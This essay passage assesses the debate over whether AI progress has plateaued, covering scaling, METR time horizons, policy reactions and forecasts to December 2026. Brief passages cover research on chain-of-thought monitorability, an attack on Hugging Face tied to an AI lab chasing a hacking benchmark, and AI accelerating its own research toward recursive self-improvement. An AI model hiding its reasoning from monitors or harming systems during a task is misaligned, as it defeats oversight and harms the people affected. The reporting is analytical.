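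Epoch AI's explanation is mostly about cost. Until the autumn of 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more useful, so a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needed only $20 million and $2 million. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at programming.

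OpenAI also lacked enough spare chips for a training run 100 times larger than GPT-4's. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that the company had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Such a run would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months, and OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and test new methods. These are outside estimates, and the two articles are not independent evidence because Transformer took many of its figures from Epoch AI.

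GPT-4.5, which OpenAI code-named Orion, is a much better test of scale, with about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a trend between pre-training compute and benchmark scores for eight Llama 3 models, then extends it to GPT-4.5. Meta released the eight models within eight months, in sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and presumably trained them in similar ways, so differences in their scores should mostly reflect pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend.

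This is useful evidence against the claim that scaling had stopped working, but it compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a trend set by Meta's Llama 3 models, and OpenAI may have refined its model in ways that Meta had not. One reader commented that it is very hard to separate the effects of pre-training and post-training without access to the models as they were before post-training.

Newport could also accept the result and say that the trend itself was the problem, since a scaling law can hold even when the next step along it is no longer worth the price. GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, which was about 50 times cheaper, and OpenAI announced within a month and a half that it would withdraw GPT-4.5. That would be a pre-training slowdown in the sense that matters to a company. Newport's critics mostly don't dispute such a slowdown, but they deny that it leads to a capability plateau.

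### Whether post-training could take over

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, replied directly to Newport, arguing that progress had not stalled. The conversation first aired on the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has an interest in the answer, and Labenz republished it on his own podcast as *Is AI Stalling Out?* Still, he agreed with Newport that students use AI to avoid effort, and he worried that companies were using AI to speed up their own research without enough control. He found it strange to go from those worries to taking comfort in the idea that AI was "flatlining".

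Labenz accepted that scaling is not a law of nature and that GPT-5's gains came from post-training. But he thought the companies might have found "a steeper gradient of improvement", so that a dollar spent on post-training now produced more progress than one spent on pre-training. As evidence that size still helped, he cited SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts. Models of o3's class got about 50% and GPT-4.5 about 65%, so the larger model correctly answered nearly a third of the questions the others had missed. GPT-5 scored about the same as o3, which fits Epoch AI's view that GPT-5 was not a larger model.

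A smaller model can partly make up for not knowing facts by reading them when it needs them. Labenz recalled that the public version of GPT-4 could take in only 8,000 tokens, about 15 pages, whereas newer models could reason carefully over dozens of research papers. He estimated that the limit had grown a hundredfold. That is too high for OpenAI's models, since GPT-5's limit is 50 times the 8,000 tokens he remembered and only 12 times the limit of the larger GPT-4 version that Lovely found.

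Labenz's best example was mathematics. GPT-4 had struggled with high-school problems, but in the summer of 2025 reasoning models from more than one company reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without tools. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, the best score had risen from 2% to about 25% in roughly a year. Like Lovely, Labenz blamed OpenAI's frequent releases for hiding the total gain.

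Newport could answer that an Olympiad problem contains everything needed to solve it, unlike most problems at work. Labenz himself kept a picture of a tic-tac-toe game in which one player had blundered, and only the newest models sometimes noticed that the other player could force a win. Still, the Olympiad result fits poorly with Newport's comparison of post-training to tuning a car. It would be surprising if tuning alone could take a model from school exercises to problems that defeat most mathematics students.

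It is harder to say whether such gains could continue, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave Newport's side a better argument than any in the essay. His *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published on October 20, 2025, separates two uses of compute that people often conflate. A company can pay once for more reinforcement learning, or it can let the finished model think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses it.

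OpenAI had published charts showing how o1's score on a mathematics competition rose with thinking time and with reinforcement learning. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so matching the gain from longer thinking would take about 10,000 times as much. Ord then compared this with a step in the GPT series, which had used 100 times more pre-training. Other researchers had found that such a step was worth about 1,000 times more thinking. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking time for the same gain, Ord estimated that matching the step would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

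The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap only because companies had started with almost none of it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, as xAI's own chart suggested they did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as high. Ord thought there might be one more jump beyond GPT-5 before further increases became too expensive.

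Ord called the gains so far impressive and said they had let the era of scaling continue after pre-training stalled. His forecast of trouble does not depend on those gains being narrow or illusory, so it is compatible with nearly everything Labenz said about the past two years, but it conflicts with Labenz's confidence about the next two.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed that longer thinking was often the better buy, but pointed out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its chart and that Ord had estimated slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study, at a much smaller scale, a newer method more than doubled it. The cost of reaching a given level of ability was also falling by a factor of five to ten each year, so a result that was too expensive at first might soon be affordable.

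The experts also disagreed about how useful post-training compute is compared with pre-training compute. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, but by Ord's figures it is far less useful. Both relied on very little public data. They agreed that reinforcement learning could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. Epoch AI expected companies to return to larger pre-training runs once that growth slowed, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

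### "A.I." and language models

Critics also objected to the essay's title, which asks about A.I. when nearly all the evidence concerns language models. Interactivist's *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This? (Rolls Eyes)* complained that Newport used the two terms interchangeably, and Labenz made the same point with better examples. Researchers at MIT had used specialised biology models to design new antibiotics that worked against resistant bacteria. Robots that could barely balance a few years earlier could now cross rough ground and recover from a kick. Labenz expected developers to combine such systems with language models, as they had already done with images.

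The objection is a fairer criticism of the essay's title than of the essay itself. The subtitle refers to large language models, and Newport was answering executives whose forecasts rested mainly on those models. He also allowed that other techniques might one day automate the jobs that language models could not. Better robots would not support a prediction that chatbots were about to replace half of entry-level office workers, but they do count against the broader reassurance that readers could take from the title.

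### The plateau story in Washington

Some critics worried more about the American government than about Newport's readers. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would accept the story of a slowdown and see preparing for powerful AI as less urgent. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the reaction to the panic over a Chinese model in January 2025. He thought people had overrated a good but ordinary release then and were underrating one now. He and Lovely both quoted Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate in Washington, who said that people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed.

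Lovely went further and described "real policy consequences". Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", and by Lovely's account Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China followed shortly afterwards. The dates do not support the suggestion that one led to the other. Nvidia had announced on July 14, more than three weeks before GPT-5 came out, that the government had promised it the licences (Fortune, 2025). The White House had published its AI Action Plan on July 23, also before the launch, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

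Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks was optimistic partly because vigorous competition made it less likely that a single model would suddenly race ahead of the rest. That could be true even while all the models improved quickly, so his argument did not depend much on GPT-5 being poor.

Lovely's other evidence came from a Financial Times article, which quoted a think-tank researcher linking the administration's push to export American AI to a changed view of how suddenly AI might advance. But Lovely also accused the newspaper of choosing its story in advance and of quoting Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, without his warning that progress was still rapid. It is awkward for Lovely to dismiss the article's account of AI progress and then rely on its account of Washington's thinking.

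Mowshowitz was more careful about cause and effect. He feared that a false impression of failure could lead to very poor decisions, but acknowledged that the administration had already been pursuing market share for American chips. He wrote that GPT-5 was "the latest talking point, but it changes nothing". The clearest sign that officials were using the story is a remark by Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI. Transformer's *AI's child safety failures are becoming unignorable* quotes him as saying that the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence was "now effectively proven wrong". But neither Lovely nor Mowshowitz identified a decision that the government made differently because of this argument.

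## How the forecast fared by December 2026

Newport forecast "steady but gradual advances" for AI tools over the next few years. He expected certain fields, including programming and academia, to change dramatically, but wrote that AI "may not massively disrupt the job market". He gave no figures and made the whole forecast conditional on the moderate view of AI being correct, so nobody can simply mark it right or wrong. By December 2026, only sixteen months had passed, which is a short time to judge a forecast covering a few years.

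### How much better the models became

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported that GPT-5 Pro, the strongest version, scored 42% with tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, gives a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2, also with tools, which means it got fewer than half as many questions wrong as GPT-5 Pro.

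METR's time horizons grew even faster. In the table, GPT-5's figure at 80% success comes from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from a podcast episode by Newport.

| Model | Date | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | a little over 1 hour |
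| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours | about 3 hours |

At that point METR was running out of hard tasks, and it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20, 2026, it published an update with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the update's main result, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 17-fold in just over 15 months. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it had doubled every 6.2 months.

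The individual figures are rough. In March, METR (2026) said it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone could often double or halve a horizon. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. The trend is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%.

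Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for models, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was 5 minutes and GPT-5's was over two hours, so part of that gain was relatively easy. The gains since GPT-5 at 50% success are more impressive because they were all above 30 minutes, where progress is harder.

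Forecasters who expected fast progress were surprised too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She raised her guess to over 100 hours. The horizon in November, a working week, was well above her first guess but well below her second.

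Newport acknowledged that professional programmers had begun to rely on coding agents around the turn of the year. METR's older test suite included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

Mathematics changed even more. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative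 of the P versus NP problem, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question had been open since the late 1970s. When Newport wrote his essay, the best models had only just reached gold-medal standard in a competition for school students, so the progress since then was not gradual.

### Whether larger pre-training mattered again

Companies publish too little about their training runs to answer this properly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, helps a little with the older models. GPT-4 scores about 126. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times as much pre-training compute, scores 137. GPT-5 scores 150, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5. The margins of error are wide, especially for GPT-4, but larger pre-training still seems to have helped, and post-training seems to have helped at least as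 much for less compute. This fits Newport's account of what the companies did, but fits less well with his view that the results were narrow.

Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6's compute is hard to check because the evidence about newer models is mostly indirect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which leaves open how much compute each received. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), but the extra compute could just as easily have gone to reinforcement learning as to a larger pre-training run.

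The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they found that a model's ability to reason without writing down its steps closely tracks improvements in pre-training. So pre-training was still adding something useful that written reasoning does not account for. But better data or methods can also improve pre-training, so this doesn't show that size was the cause.

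### Newport's defence

By May 2026 METR's curve had risen so steeply that people were posting it online as a sign of approaching superintelligence. In *Is AI About to "Eat Everything"?*, Newport (2026) called METR's benchmark well designed but objected to what people read into the results. He said the benchmark covers a particular set of software tasks, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do whatever takes a person 12 hours. He suggested treating the hours as an abstract scale of difficulty.

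To explain the rise, Newport repeated the essay's account of a turn from pre-training to post-training, now dating the pre-training wall to the summer of 2024. He said the companies then looked for areas with plenty of clearly right and wrong answers. Programming was the obvious choice, and it had paying customers. The companies also worked hard on coding harnesses. A leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, had revealed masses of hand-written rules, which Newport compared to the expert systems of early AI. He thought the harnesses were the main reason for the jump in early 2026.

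Newport also compared AI progress to travel up a river with many tributaries, each a possible use of the technology. You can't tell how far AI will get in one use until you try, and progress in one doesn't predict progress in another. He preferred this picture to the one many people have, of water rising over a mountainous landscape and covering higher and higher peaks. Programming had gone well, and he called the coding tools "a real success story", but an AI that handles all your email might soon stall.

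Some of this doesn't fit METR's numbers. Newport showed the chart on a linear scale and saw a flat line from GPT-2 until 2024, followed by a take-off. Anything that doubles regularly looks like that on a linear scale. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and Newport himself says companies were concentrating on pre-training in that period. The curve was already climbing without post-training and harnesses, though they could explain why the doubling has since become faster.

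Newport's point about harnesses is hard to test. He said that METR uses the best coding harness it can find. METR does choose a harness after trying each model on a small set of tasks, and its options include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, ReAct and Triframe. But Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR evaluated most models in its own harness. Improvements to Claude Code can't explain a gain between two models that METR ran in the same harness. To show that harnesses caused the jump, Newport would need results for one model in both an old harness and a new one, and he cites none.

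AI's abilities do vary between areas as much as Newport says. In January, METR (2026) reported that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because models see poorly. Yet *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found similar exponential growth across areas including self-driving and computer use, despite very different starting points. Computer use has improved since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took nearly twice as long per task.

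Newport's other evidence was the Epoch Capabilities Index. He showed a chart of it by the writer Ramez Naam, on which the same models that had risen steeply on METR's curve made "slow and steady" progress along a straight line. Epoch AI, however, found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. Growth sped up in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models were emerging.

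Newport's comparison is misleading because a straight line on the index and an exponential curve in hours can describe the same progress. GPT-5 scores 24 points above GPT-4 on the index, and its time horizon is nearly five doublings longer. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166, 16 points above GPT-5, with a time horizon about four doublings longer. So each doubling has corresponded to roughly four or five points on the index. Lee also gives Astra a higher score for mathematics (170) than for software engineering (164), so programming doesn't account for its lead.

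However, machines can check answers in mathematics and programming, and Newport's case is much better for work where they can't. For METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

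Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The trial covered only recent models, so it doesn't show how quickly models have improved.

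In November, Naam (2026) returned to the subject in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing data on real work inside OpenAI and Google with the time horizons that people estimate from a model's index score. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He was criticising extrapolations more than METR's own measurements, and messy research work will always give lower figures than tidy test tasks. But he also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This slower growth is harder for Newport's critics to explain, because they usually argue that models start lower on messy work and improve at a similar rate.

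### Superintelligence and self-improvement

In September 2026, several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, replied that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that scaling language models alone "won't be nearly enough". He dismissed the idea that models will program better versions of themselves, calling it a story that futurists have told since the 1960s.

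Newport was no longer reassuring, though. He thought belief in superintelligence made OpenAI and Anthropic reckless, and he called for intervention. His example was that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He blamed the attack on OpenAI's eagerness to do well on a hacking test. He also insisted that AI is not the same as language models, a point critics had made about the title of his own essay.

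Some evidence on self-improvement came two months later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its research. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI's own contribution is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty for the speedup as 1.3 to 3 times.

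Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take help equivalent to about ten times as much research labour. Progress depends on both training compute and better methods, so if only methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour grows, it must grow by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. She chose the higher figure of about ten because new ideas also get harder to find.

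Every step of that estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. In June, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Newport could still be right that superintelligence is a long way off. But he treated appeals to self-improvement as a way to avoid technical detail, and METR has since tried to measure self-improvement.

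### The market and jobs

Zitron told Newport that AI was a "fifty-billion-dollar market", and Marcus allowed that it might be $100 billion. Zitron's figure of $35 billion in 18 months comes to about $23 billion a year for the seven largest technology companies, so both left room for sales to grow two- to fourfold. The spending that worried Zitron has continued, increasingly on borrowed money. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Borrowing on that scale shows that the companies expect to earn a lot from AI, but their actual earnings may be very different.

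Newport's forecast about jobs has done better than his forecast about the models. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of using AI.

Call centres are among the workplaces most exposed to chatbots. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, though that doesn't prove they caused it. In the Philippines, call centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association. A fall of about 5% in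 nearly three years is far less severe than the 10–20% unemployment that Amodei warned of, but his range of one to five years runs until May 2030.
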